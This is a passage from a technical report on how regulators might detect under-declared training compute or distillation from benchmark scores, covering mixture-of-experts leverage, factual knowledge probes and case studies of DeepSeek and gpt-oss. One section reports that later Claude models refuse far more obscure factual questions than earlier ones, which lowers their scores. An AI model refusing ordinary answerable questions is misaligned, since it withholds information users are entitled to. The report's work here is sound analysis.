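The evidence on general ability is less reassuring. Phi-4 matched Qwen2.5-72B on MATH and MMLU but scored eight points below it on PhiBench, whose questions Microsoft's team wrote. The team used PhiBench to guide development, which should have helped Phi-4. On LiveBench, whose questions change regularly, Phi-4 scored barely higher than Qwen2.5-14B. Both tests cover a wider range of skills than the academic benchmarks, so leakage is not the only possible reason for Phi-4's weaker results on them.

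Phi-4's training also included practice with the exam format. About 133,000 of the 250,000 examples in its first round of preference optimisation were multiple-choice questions, the format of GPQA, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. That round raised its MMLU-Pro score by eight points and lowered its IFEval score by three. Such training isn't improper, but it probably raises exam scores more than general ability.

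### What a regulator would have concluded from the scores

Whether a regulator would have flagged Phi-4 depends on which scores it looked at. On the five academic and programming tests at the top of the table, Phi-4's excess, averaged on a log scale, is about 15, which implies 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator using these scores would have flagged the model and suspected that Microsoft had crossed the EU threshold without saying so. Across all eleven usable benchmarks, the average excess is 3.7, which implies 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would not be flagged at a limit of 6.3. Without IFEval, where Phi-4 did exceptionally badly, the average is 6.0, just under the limit.

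The suspicion of hidden compute would almost certainly have been wrong. Reaching 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation would have taken more than nine times the reported chip time. The public weights confirm that the model has 14 billion parameters, so reaching that total would also have required training on about 155 trillion tokens instead of the reported 10 trillion. A regulator who suspected a stronger teacher would have been right, and could have confirmed it in Microsoft's report.

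## How does a mixture-of-experts design distort the estimate?

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small fraction of its parameters to process each token. Its training compute therefore depends on the number of parameters active per token rather than the total, and confusing the two can inflate an estimate more than tenfold. Such a model also tends to be more capable than a *dense* model (one in which every parameter processes every token) trained with the same compute. An auditor who compares it with dense models may therefore conclude that its developer used more compute than it declared, even if the developer declared everything.

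### How a token finds its experts

Each layer of a standard language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention part but replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, known as experts. A small component called the router chooses a few experts for each token.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has experts in 58 of its 61 layers. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each of these layers has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 others that a router chooses from. The router gives each of the 256 a score between 0 and 1, adds a small bias to each score, and picks the 8 highest. The layer then adds up the outputs of those 8 and the shared expert, weighting the 8 by their scores before the bias was added. After every training step, the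 training program slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones, so that all of them get a share of the text.

A layer-by-layer count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives 11.3 billion expert parameters in each of these layers. Only 9 of the 257 experts process a given token, so 396 million of these parameters are active, exactly as many as in the feed-forward part of each of the model's three dense layers. An expert layer therefore takes almost the same compute per token as a dense one but stores nearly 29 times as many feed-forward parameters. The experts hold about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

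Unused experts save compute on the backward pass too. An expert that didn't process a token had no effect on the prediction, so it gets no gradient from that token. This is why the N in the 6ND formula counts only active parameters, a rule that Epoch AI also follows. Experts that one token skips still learn from other tokens. If 8 of 256 experts are chosen for each token and the load is even, each expert trains on about 1/32 of the training text, or about 460 billion tokens for DeepSeek-V3.

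### DeepSeek-V3's compute, counted both ways

DeepSeek reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so pre-training took

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If we treat the model as dense and count all 671 billion parameters, we get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 18 times the correct figure, and six times the EU threshold rather than a third of it.

The reported chip time supports the lower figure. DeepSeek says pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Performing 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time would require each chip to average 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, about a third of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The dense figure would require 6.2 × 10^15 a second, roughly three times the chip's top speed even in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek mostly used. This check relies on DeepSeek's own figures, and critics have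 disputed its declared cost.

The 6ND formula leaves out attention compute, which matters more for sparse models than for large dense ones. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes it. For DeepSeek-V3, which trained on passages of 4,096 tokens, attention adds about 11% and brings the total to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The paper's own test models needed between 7 and 17 operations per active parameter for each token, compared with 6 in the formula. At the top of that range, the formula would understate compute by a factor of 2.8, although those models were small and trained on passages twice as long as DeepSeek-V3's.

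Estimates from chip time can err in the other direction. The experts are on different chips, which must exchange data for every token, so sparse models use the hardware less efficiently. The Amazon study *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) estimates that on 512 chips its sparsest design would take 1.7 times as long per operation as its least sparse one. An auditor who assumed the same utilisation for both would overestimate the sparse model's compute by that factor.

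### How much capability sparsity buys

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, a study from Ant Group, measure the advantage of a sparse model as its *efficiency leverage*:

leverage = compute a dense model needs / compute the sparse model needs

A mixture-of-experts model has a leverage of 3 if a dense model needs three times as much training compute to reach the same loss. Estimating the sparse model's compute from a baseline of otherwise similar dense models will therefore, on average, give three times the true amount.

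Early studies reached different conclusions about whether the advantage of sparse models lasts as models grow. In 2022, Clark and colleagues trained sparse and dense models of many sizes on a fixed amount of text and concluded that experts help only up to a certain size. In 2024, Krajewski and colleagues also varied the amount of text and found that sparse models kept their advantage, especially with many small experts. Tian and colleagues think the fixed dataset misled Clark's group. For a given amount of compute, a sparse model does best with fewer active parameters and more tokens than a dense one, so training both on the same amount of text leaves the sparse model undertrained.

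Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted one formula to more than 280 dense and sparse models. For a fixed number of experts, it reduces to

loss = m × N^μ + n × D^ν + 1.36

where N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other four values depend on the number of experts.

| Experts, one active per token | m | μ | n | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
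| 1 (dense) | 30.4 | −0.182 | 54.0 | −0.197 |
| 8 | 21.8 | −0.168 | 119.9 | −0.234 |
| 32 | 16.5 | −0.156 | 234.7 | −0.265 |

To calculate the leverage, we find the lowest loss a sparse model can reach with a given amount of compute, then divide the compute a dense model needs to match that loss by the sparse model's compute. With 10^22 FLOP, the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters, trains on 137 billion tokens and reaches a loss of 2.07. A dense model needs about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP to reach the same loss, so the leverage is about 3.5.

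Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models and fitted the leverage directly. With their coefficients, the formula is approximately

leverage = (A + 0.016)^p

p = 1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀ C − 0.117 log₂ G + 0.0167 (log₂ G)²

A is the share of experts active for each token, and C is the training compute. G is the expert granularity, which is twice the model's internal width divided by the width of one expert, so a higher G means smaller experts. With 3.1% of experts active, a G of 12 and 10^22 FLOP of training compute, the leverage is 7.2.

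They tested this prediction by training a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute, but the final losses were almost the same, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 on benchmarks to the dense model's 44.0. On individual benchmarks, however, the sparse model was as much as 16 points ahead (HumanEval+) and 12 behind (BBH), so an auditor who looked at only one of those two would badly misjudge the leverage.

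The leverage of 7.2 is about twice the 3.5 from Ludziejewski and colleagues, even though about 3% of the experts are active in both cases. Most of the gap seems to come from expert size. Ludziejewski and colleagues used large experts, equivalent to a G of about 0.7. At that value, the Ant Group formula gives a leverage of about 3, although a G of 0.7 is below the range of 2 to 16 that Tian and colleagues tested.

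| Design | Training compute, FLOP | Leverage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 large experts, one active | 10^22 | 2.0 | Ludziejewski and colleagues |
| 32 large experts, one active | 10^20 | 2.9 | Ludziejewski and colleagues |
| 32 large experts, one active | 10^22 | 3.5 | Ludziejewski and colleagues |
| Small experts, 3.1% active | 10^22 | 7.2 | Tian and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3's design, 3.5% active | 3.3 × 10^24 | 12 | Tian and colleagues, extrapolated |

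The last row is the least certain because DeepSeek-V3 took about 650 times as much compute as the sparse model in the Ant Group test, and nobody has published a controlled comparison at that scale.

Results from 2026 suggest that even sparser designs would gain more. Li, Rothermel and colleagues compared over 2,000 training runs in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) and found that loss kept falling as they added inactive experts, up to 128 times as many expert parameters as were active. Sarkar and colleagues found the same trend until about 98% of all parameters were inactive, compared with 94% in DeepSeek-V3. When they fixed the number of chips and the training time, the sparsest design was no longer the best, because the chips completed fewer operations. Developers may therefore stop well short of the sparsest possible model.

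Mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage over dense ones in very small training runs. Li and colleagues trained models with 10 and 20 million active parameters, which beat dense ones only after getting 20 and 5 times as much data, respectively. An auditor who measured leverage on small models would therefore underestimate it for a model like Heron.

### Flagging the honest, missing the dishonest

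Suppose an auditor fits the baseline only to dense models. As in the earlier worked example, honestly reported models of the same design have a spread of 0.4 in log₁₀ compute, and the auditor flags any model whose capability implies more than 6.3 times its reported compute. Sparse models get more capability from the same compute, so even honestly reported ones will sit above the curve by that gain, and many will be flagged.

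If the baseline contains only sparse models, a dense model falls below the curve by the same factor, so its developer can hide that much compute without the model looking better than average.

| Leverage of the sparse models | Honest sparse models flagged on a dense baseline | Dense models with tenfold under-reporting caught on a sparse baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 69% |
| 2 | 11% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 26% | 19% |
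| 7 | 54% | 5% |
| 12 | 76% | 1% |

At a leverage of 7, an auditor using a dense baseline would flag more than half of the sparse models whose developers declared their compute honestly. An auditor using a sparse baseline would miss 19 out of 20 dense models whose developers declared only a tenth of the compute they used.

Including both sparse and dense models in the baseline doesn't solve the problem. If half the baseline models are sparse with a leverage of 7, the curve runs between the two groups and the spread grows from 0.4 to 0.58, which raises the two-standard-deviation limit to 14.6. Only 3% of honest sparse models cross that limit, and the auditor catches 74% of sparse models with tenfold under-reporting but only 7% of dense models with the same under-reporting. The overall false-flag rate looks fine, so the auditor could easily fail to notice how rarely the test catches dense models.

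Mixture-of-experts designs may have distorted published estimates, including Epoch AI's 4.6-fold overestimate of DeepSeek-V2's compute. DeepSeek-V2 has 21 billion active parameters out of 236 billion, while the models Epoch AI names as typical reference points, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron-4, are dense. Sparsity alone could explain an error of that size, though DeepSeek's methods were also unusually good.

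### Correcting for sparsity

The simplest correction is to fit separate curves to dense and sparse models. This removes most of the bias, but sparse models differ a lot from one another. If half of them have a leverage of 2 and the other half 7, their spread rises to 0.48 and the limit rises to 9.3. The auditor then catches 53% of tenfold under-reporting instead of 69%. Trustworthy data are also scarcer for sparse models. Apertus 70B, the largest open anchor, is dense, and Instella-MoE, which is sparse, would have to train on about 60 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP.

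Alternatively, an auditor can keep the dense curve and divide each sparse model's excess by its estimated leverage. DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test because DeepSeek ran its base model and two dense models through the same evaluation. DeepSeek-V3 scored 64.4% on MMLU-Pro. The table converts its lead over each dense model into compute, using the slope from the Mertens data of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute.

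| Dense model used for comparison | Training compute, FLOP | MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek-V3's excess | Excess divided by a leverage of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 52.8% | 44 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 58.3% | 4.8 | 0.4 |

After the correction, DeepSeek-V3 no longer shows an alarming excess compared with Llama, which is the right result if its declared compute is accurate. The correction is too large in the comparison with Qwen. If the developer of a similar model declared only a tenth of its compute, the corrected excess compared with Qwen would be about 4, still below the limit of 6.3. The choice of dense model for comparison matters about as much as the correction itself, since the two rows differ by a factor of nine.

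An auditor could also easily mistake other advantages for sparsity in the Llama comparison. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B predicted held-out text almost equally well (0.548 and 0.542 bits per byte, where lower is better), but Llama used 11.5 times as much compute. That ratio is close to the extrapolated leverage of 12, though probably partly by luck. Qwen2.5-72B, which is also dense, beat Llama on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH with a fifth of the compute, so Llama is not a good measure of what a dense model can do.

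An auditor could instead estimate the effect from released models by extending the Mertens equation with a term for the ratio of total to active parameters. But sparse models tend to be newer, and companies with efficient methods, such as DeepSeek, were among the first to rely on them. This would make it hard to separate the effect of sparsity from the effects of release date and developer.

The correction for a mixture-of-experts design may need to grow with training compute. With the coefficients from Ludziejewski and colleagues, the leverage of a 32-expert model grows by only 9% for each tenfold increase in compute, but in the Ant Group formula it grows by about 25%. For DeepSeek-V3's design, the leverage is 6.7 at 10^22 FLOP and 12 at the model's actual compute, so a correction fixed at the smaller scale would be too small by a factor of 1.8. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts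 Transformers* (2026) gives some support for using one correction at all sizes, because in some settings adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law, not its exponents.

### What the auditor has to know about the model

The Ant Group formula needs the share of active experts, their size and the training compute. The auditor has to use the declared compute, but a tenfold understatement lowers the estimated leverage by only about a fifth. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses total parameters, active parameters, tokens, expert size and the proportion of active experts that are shared. That paper reports that shared experts help significantly, while Li and colleagues found that they make no difference or do harm. The auditor can probably ignore them, because Tian and colleagues and Li and colleagues agree that other choices matter much more.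 Wan and colleagues also found that larger models tolerate a wider range of designs without losing much performance, so small errors about the architecture should matter less near the legal threshold.

Anyone can read all the architectural details of an open-weight model from its published files, but the developer of a closed model may disclose none of them, so the auditor has to consider every plausible design.

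Suppose Heron is a closed model and its excess of 10 was calculated against a dense baseline. If Heron is also dense, the excess stays at 10. If it has 8 large experts and a leverage of 2, the excess falls to 5, which is below the flag limit. With DeepSeek-V3's design, the leverage at Heron's declared compute would be about 13, and the excess would fall to 0.8. The auditor therefore needs to ask how many total and active parameters Heron has before deciding whether to flag it.

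The developer has an incentive to exaggerate the model's total parameter count, because a sparser design would account for more of the capability that its reported training compute doesn't explain. Scores on benchmarks of obscure facts are a partial check, because a model's total parameter count predicts how many of these facts it knows.

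## Does weak factual knowledge beside strong reasoning reveal distillation?

Weak factual knowledge beside strong reasoning suggests a small model that got its reasoning skill from something other than size. That could be distillation, but careful data selection and long reasoning training can produce the same pattern. The pattern is evidence against the developer having secretly spent compute on training a much larger model, because such a model would usually know more.

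### Why facts take up room

A model that has learned a general method, such as the quadratic formula, can solve new problems without memorising their answers. No method produces the founding year of Eliot, Maine, so a model must either have 1810 stored in its parameters or guess. If every year from 1500 to 2025 is equally likely, storing the right one takes about 9 bits, since the range covers roughly 2^9 years.

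Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that they can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu estimates is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their models memorised text until they reached capacity and only then began to learn general patterns. At these rates, storing a founding year takes between 2.5 and 4.5 parameters. Real models probably store less per parameter, because many facts appear too rarely in their training data to be learned.

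Reasoning can reduce how much a model needs to store when facts depend on one another. A model that has stored a person's birth year can work out their age in any later year. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) gives a formula for this in which each stored fact determines a fixed number of others. The memory limit still applies, but the model needs to store fewer independent facts. A test of storage therefore needs *knowledge probes*, questions about obscure facts that a model must have stored because it cannot work them out.

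*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes an extreme case of strong reasoning with weaker factual knowledge. Its developers report that the model, which has only 3 billion parameters, performs about as well as top systems on mathematics and coding but trails larger models on GPQA Diamond. They suggest that reasoning compresses into a small reusable core, whereas broad knowledge needs many parameters.

### 1,400 questions in seven tiers

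Li used this to estimate a closed model's size from the obscure facts it knows. The test has 1,400 questions, split evenly into seven tiers of obscurity. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the fifth about the year Eliot was founded, and the seventh about which country contains the mountain Tadekho Hill (Canada).

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, nearly all of them easy, since a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database, and a further 345 are about computer scientists. For those, the model being tested has to name the researcher's field and one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors, which makes guessing harder. Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from earlier versions of the test.

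Six reference models, ranging from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the first six tiers. A question belongs to a model's tier if that model answers it correctly and the next smaller one doesn't. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six can answer. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which usually means the question is ambiguous.

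A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers, and a wrong answer counts the same as "I don't know". Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ N

N is the total number of parameters in billions. The line predicts 56% for a model with 100 billion parameters and 72% for one with a trillion. It fits well, with an R² of 0.91.

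Suppose a model with 50 billion parameters scores 41% but the line predicts 51%. The 10 missing points correspond to a factor of 10^(10/15.9), or about 4.3, in parameter count, so the model knows about as much as a typical model with 12 billion parameters. Li's 90% prediction interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, or about 8 points, so a 10-point shortfall is unusual but only just outside the normal scatter.

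That interval is too narrow for closed models. Li excluded models from the fit if they refused to answer pathologically often or if post-training had damaged them, and an auditor can't rule out that a closed model is one of these. Such models aren't rare. Of about a hundred results for open models of known size, at least seven are more than 10 points below the line. Hermes 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, scored like a model with 22 billion parameters. MiniMax-M1 has 456 billion parameters and scored like a model with 16 billion, but it also missed about a third of the easiest questions, so it probably mishandled the test.

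### What knowledge probes do better than ordinary benchmarks

An auditor can compare a new model with older ones, because scores on factual probes have barely changed over time for models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). Other researchers have estimated that capability per parameter on ordinary benchmarks doubles about every 3.5 months. If factual knowledge followed that trend, probe scores would rise by 1.29 points a month. Even the top of Li's interval is only 4 points a year, equivalent to making a model 1.8 times as large.

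Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, probe scores also tracked total parameters (R² = 0.67) more closely than active ones (R² = 0.41). This makes sense if each fact is stored in experts that most tokens skip. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because the active counts cluster between about 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range lowers R² even when the predictions are good. In the first version of the study, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

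Other tests offer some support. Developers had published SimpleQA scores for ten of the open models, and these track size almost as closely as the probes do (R² of 0.90). GPQA Diamond scores track size much less closely (R² of 0.52). Li also cites 2023 work by Kandpal and colleagues, who found that accuracy on rare facts rises linearly with the logarithm of model size within a single model family.

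### Size is not compute

An estimate of a model's size isn't enough to work out its training compute, which also depends on how many tokens the developer trained it on and how many parameters were active for each token. Developers make very different choices about both.

| Model | Total parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Training compute, FLOP | Size implied by the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
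| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 22 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 642 billion |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 250 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 40 billion |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8 billion | 2,000 | 7.5 × 10^23 | 9 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 14 billion |

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than half as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B, but its factual knowledge matches that of a model 16 times larger. Longer training doesn't reliably add knowledge either. Llama 3-8B was trained with slightly less compute than Llama 3.1-8B, yet it scored like a model with 17 billion parameters.

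A closed model that scores 51% would have an estimated 50 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of 16 to 160 billion. If the model is dense and its developer trained it on 10 to 36 trillion tokens, the 6ND formula gives between 9 × 10^23 and 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes values on both sides of the EU threshold, so a regulator could not use it to test a compute declaration.

The size estimate is more useful for testing a developer's claims about a model's design. Suppose Heron's developer attributes its compute excess of 10 to a very sparse design like DeepSeek-V3's. With 50 billion active parameters, such a model would have about 900 billion in total, and the line predicts a score of 71%. If Heron scores 51%, its implied size is far below 900 billion and the developer's explanation looks doubtful, unless Heron refuses many questions. A score of 71% would support the explanation,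 but not conclusively, because a closed service might look up answers on the web.

### How many facts does a student learn from its teacher?

DeepSeek's distilled models suggest that students learn their teachers' skills more easily than their facts, so distillation could leave a model with strong reasoning but thin knowledge. Training Llama 3.3-70B on R1's answers made it much better at science and mathematics tests, but raised its score on the knowledge probes only from 56.8% to 57.2%. R1 scored 70.3% on the same probes.

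One reason is that a student can learn from its teacher only the facts that the teacher writes down. Wani and colleagues estimate that R1's answers contain about 600 million tokens, or 1/25,000 of the text used to pre-train Llama. A developer could pass on more facts by having the teacher write encyclopaedia articles, up to the limit of what the student can store.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tests separately whether facts and skills pass from teacher to student. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. The researchers made some teachers that knew facts the student had never seen, and others that could combine facts in a way the student had never practised. With Qwen3-4B, the teacher with new facts answered every question about them but solved fewer than 1%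 of the new combination problems, while the teacher with the new skill solved all of those problems but answered none of the fact questions. Students acquired the skill but not the facts, possibly because they practise on their own answers, which rarely contain facts they don't already know.

A teacher also tends to be least helpful on the facts its student still lacks. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) sorted factual questions into five groups by how certain the teacher, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, was about the first token of the answer. By the end of pre-training without distillation, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the most certain group and 5% of those in the least certain. Distillation that starts after this point is left mostly with facts the teacher is unsure of. Teachers with 1 and 13 billion parameters showed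 similar trends, but a much larger teacher would be certain of many more facts.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss models as a test case

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two mixture-of-experts reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they have 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion are active. At the highest reasoning setting and without tools, they scored 92.5% and 91.7% on AIME 2025. The larger model has almost six times as many parameters, but its lead was less than one percentage point on this test and much larger on tests of facts.

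| Test | Result | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
| SimpleQA | Wrong | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| PersonQA (facts about people) | Correct | 29.8% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| PersonQA (facts about people) | Wrong | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |

OpenAI says it expected the gpt-oss models' low SimpleQA scores, because smaller models know less about the world. Refusals can't explain the scores, since the larger model declined only 5% of the questions and the smaller one 2%.

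The contrast is clearest beside other models. The GPQA scores below come from different developers' test set-ups, so small differences mean little.

| Model | GPQA | Li's probes | Size implied by the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 65.4% | 390 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 70.3% | 790 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.1% | 56.4% | 106 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.5% | 43.5% | 16 billion |

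The smaller gpt-oss model tied with R1 on GPQA but scored 27 points lower on the probes. R1 is strong on both, as one would expect of a large model with reasoning training. GPT-4o has the knowledge of a large model but was not given reasoning training.

A regulator might well have flagged gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours and that gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer. Assuming 40% utilisation, gpt-oss-20b used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, against 5.2 × 10^24 for R1. With R1 as the only comparison, gpt-oss-20b's compute excess is 17. Adjusting for half a year of drift at the rates for typical models lowers this to between 7 and 10, still above a flag limit of 6.3.

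The models' weak factual knowledge would then have correctly suggested distillation. In the abstract of the model card, Agarwal, Sculley and colleagues (2025) describe the models as trained "using large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning". But distillation wasn't the only cause of the gap between knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI also used reasoning training similar to o3's, and it chose pre-training data with a focus on science, mathematics and coding as well as general knowledge. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how much each contributed.

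Both gpt-oss models know about as much as their size predicts. Size estimates from the probes are 0.9 times the true size for the larger model and 0.8 times for the smaller. For Phi-4, whose weak SimpleQA score is also consistent with a small model, the estimate is 1.1 times. An auditor who looked only for models that know far less than their size predicts would miss all three, so it is more informative to compare a model's knowledge with its own reasoning.

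### Other ways to get the same profile

Reasoning training produces strong reasoning beside weak factual knowledge without any outside teacher. DeepSeek made R1 by applying this training to V3, and R1 scored only 1.5 points higher than V3 on the knowledge probes. A developer could train a small model the same way and get strong reasoning with weak knowledge. Weak knowledge therefore makes it less likely that a developer hid a larger model, but it is not evidence against hidden reasoning training.

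Careful data selection is just as hard to tell apart from distillation. A developer who fills the training data with textbooks and code, and leaves out local history and minor celebrities, will get a capable model that knows few obscure facts. Allen-Zhu also found that putting the name of the source website in front of each training document greatly increased how much knowledge a model stored. Models of the same size can therefore differ in knowledge for reasons unrelated to any teacher model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but scored like a model with 1.5 trillion.

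Large models can also be distilled from a teacher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes laboratories that train a large model, keep it for internal use and use it to make stronger models for release. If the student is large and has had a full pre-training run, it will have broad factual knowledge. The distilled Llama model is a smaller example, because it kept all the knowledge from its own pre-training. Strong reasoning with broad knowledge therefore suggests a large model, but it doesn't rule out distillation.

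### When a model knows more than it will answer

Refusals can make a large model appear to know less than it does. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored like a model with 892 billion parameters, Opus 4.6 like one with 1.3 trillion, Opus 4.7 like one with 538 billion and Opus 4.8 like one with 236 billion. Li doesn't believe the models shrank, because the later versions refuse far more often. On the fifth tier of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% and its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85%. Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower, which would correspond to a model about 22 times smaller.

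An auditor who took the Opus 4.8 figure literally would see a model with excellent reasoning and the knowledge of a mid-sized student model, and might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had distilled it into a much smaller model. Subtracting points for wrong answers changes the estimates but doesn't settle the question. If each wrong answer loses two points, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion, while the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion, reversing the order of the two models.

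A model's factual score also depends on whether it reasons before answering. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning improved recall of facts on every model and dataset tested when models had several attempts, and that weaker models gained most. Li compared 30 pairs of results with reasoning on and off. Reasoning added 2.3 points on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. The largest gain was for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored like a model with 181 billion parameters when reasoning was off and like one with 2.2 trillion when it was on.

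An auditor can reduce these problems by running every model at both settings, asking for its best guess, and recording refusals separately from wrong answers. If a model still refuses most of the hard questions, its score is only a lower bound on its factual knowledge and can't support a claim of distillation.

### How far to trust a one-author study

The first version of Li's single-author study had serious faults. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran its analysis in a LessWrong post, *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, and found 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. These included a quarter of the questions about researchers, mostly because several researchers shared a name.

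They also found that the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. The first version subtracted points for wrong answers, so this helped small models, which guess wrongly more often. It also flattened the fitted line, which made a high score imply a far larger model. With both faults corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, and the 90% interval widened from a factor of 3.0 to a factor of 5.7 in either direction. Sturb and LawrenceC don't regard 1.5 trillion as reliable either.

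In a reply under the post, Li wrote that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without outside review, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models. His revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 doubtful questions and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. It still contains errors. In the text, Nvidia's Nemotron-70B is the worst outlier, at seven times its true size, but the results table has it at 1.2 times. The table also wrongly lists the gpt-oss models as dense.

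The finding that matters most for an audit held up better. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the test for drift with separate terms for each developer and each model family, without the reference models, and with both ways of scoring. The gain over time stayed close to zero in every version. But they used the same questions and models, so this is a check on the analysis, not an independent replication.

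Anyone repeating the test should write new questions, because the old ones are public and a developer could train on them. A model that had memorised the answers would look larger than it is, which would help a developer pass it off as a very sparse design. Li estimates his method can generate a new set in a few hours of computing time, though the checks on his first set suggest people would need much longer to verify the answers.

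## What happened when real models looked too capable for their compute?

Surprising scores started the public disputes over hidden compute and distillation, but closer study of the scores settled none of them. In the best-known case, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models performed far better than their declared compute seemed to allow. The most useful evidence for addressing doubts about compute was the weights, token counts and chip-hours that DeepSeek published. The American companies that accused it and others of distillation relied mainly on account records.

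### What DeepSeek declared

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which adds reasoning training to V3, in January 2025. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company put V3's training at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. It multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get a cost of $5.576 million. A later cost table for R1, reproduced in the online summary *DeepSeek R1*, uses the same price.

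| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, the first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

DeepSeek said that V3's total covers only the official training, not earlier research and test runs. During post-training, V3 learned reasoning from one of DeepSeek's own R1-series models, and the total presumably leaves out that model's training too.

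Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, written soon after the release and before DeepSeek gave its own figures, estimated that R1-Zero's reasoning training took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP and that getting from V3 to R1 cost about $1 million. DeepSeek's later table adds up to $294,000. At the chip speed Epoch AI assumed, 101,000 chip-hours could deliver at most 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, even if the chips never waited for data. If the table is right, R1-Zero's reasoning training took closer to 4% of V3's pre-training compute, not the fifth that outsiders had estimated. An auditor who trusted the estimate would have suspected DeepSeek of under-reporting R1's cost more than threefold.

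### The scores that raised doubts

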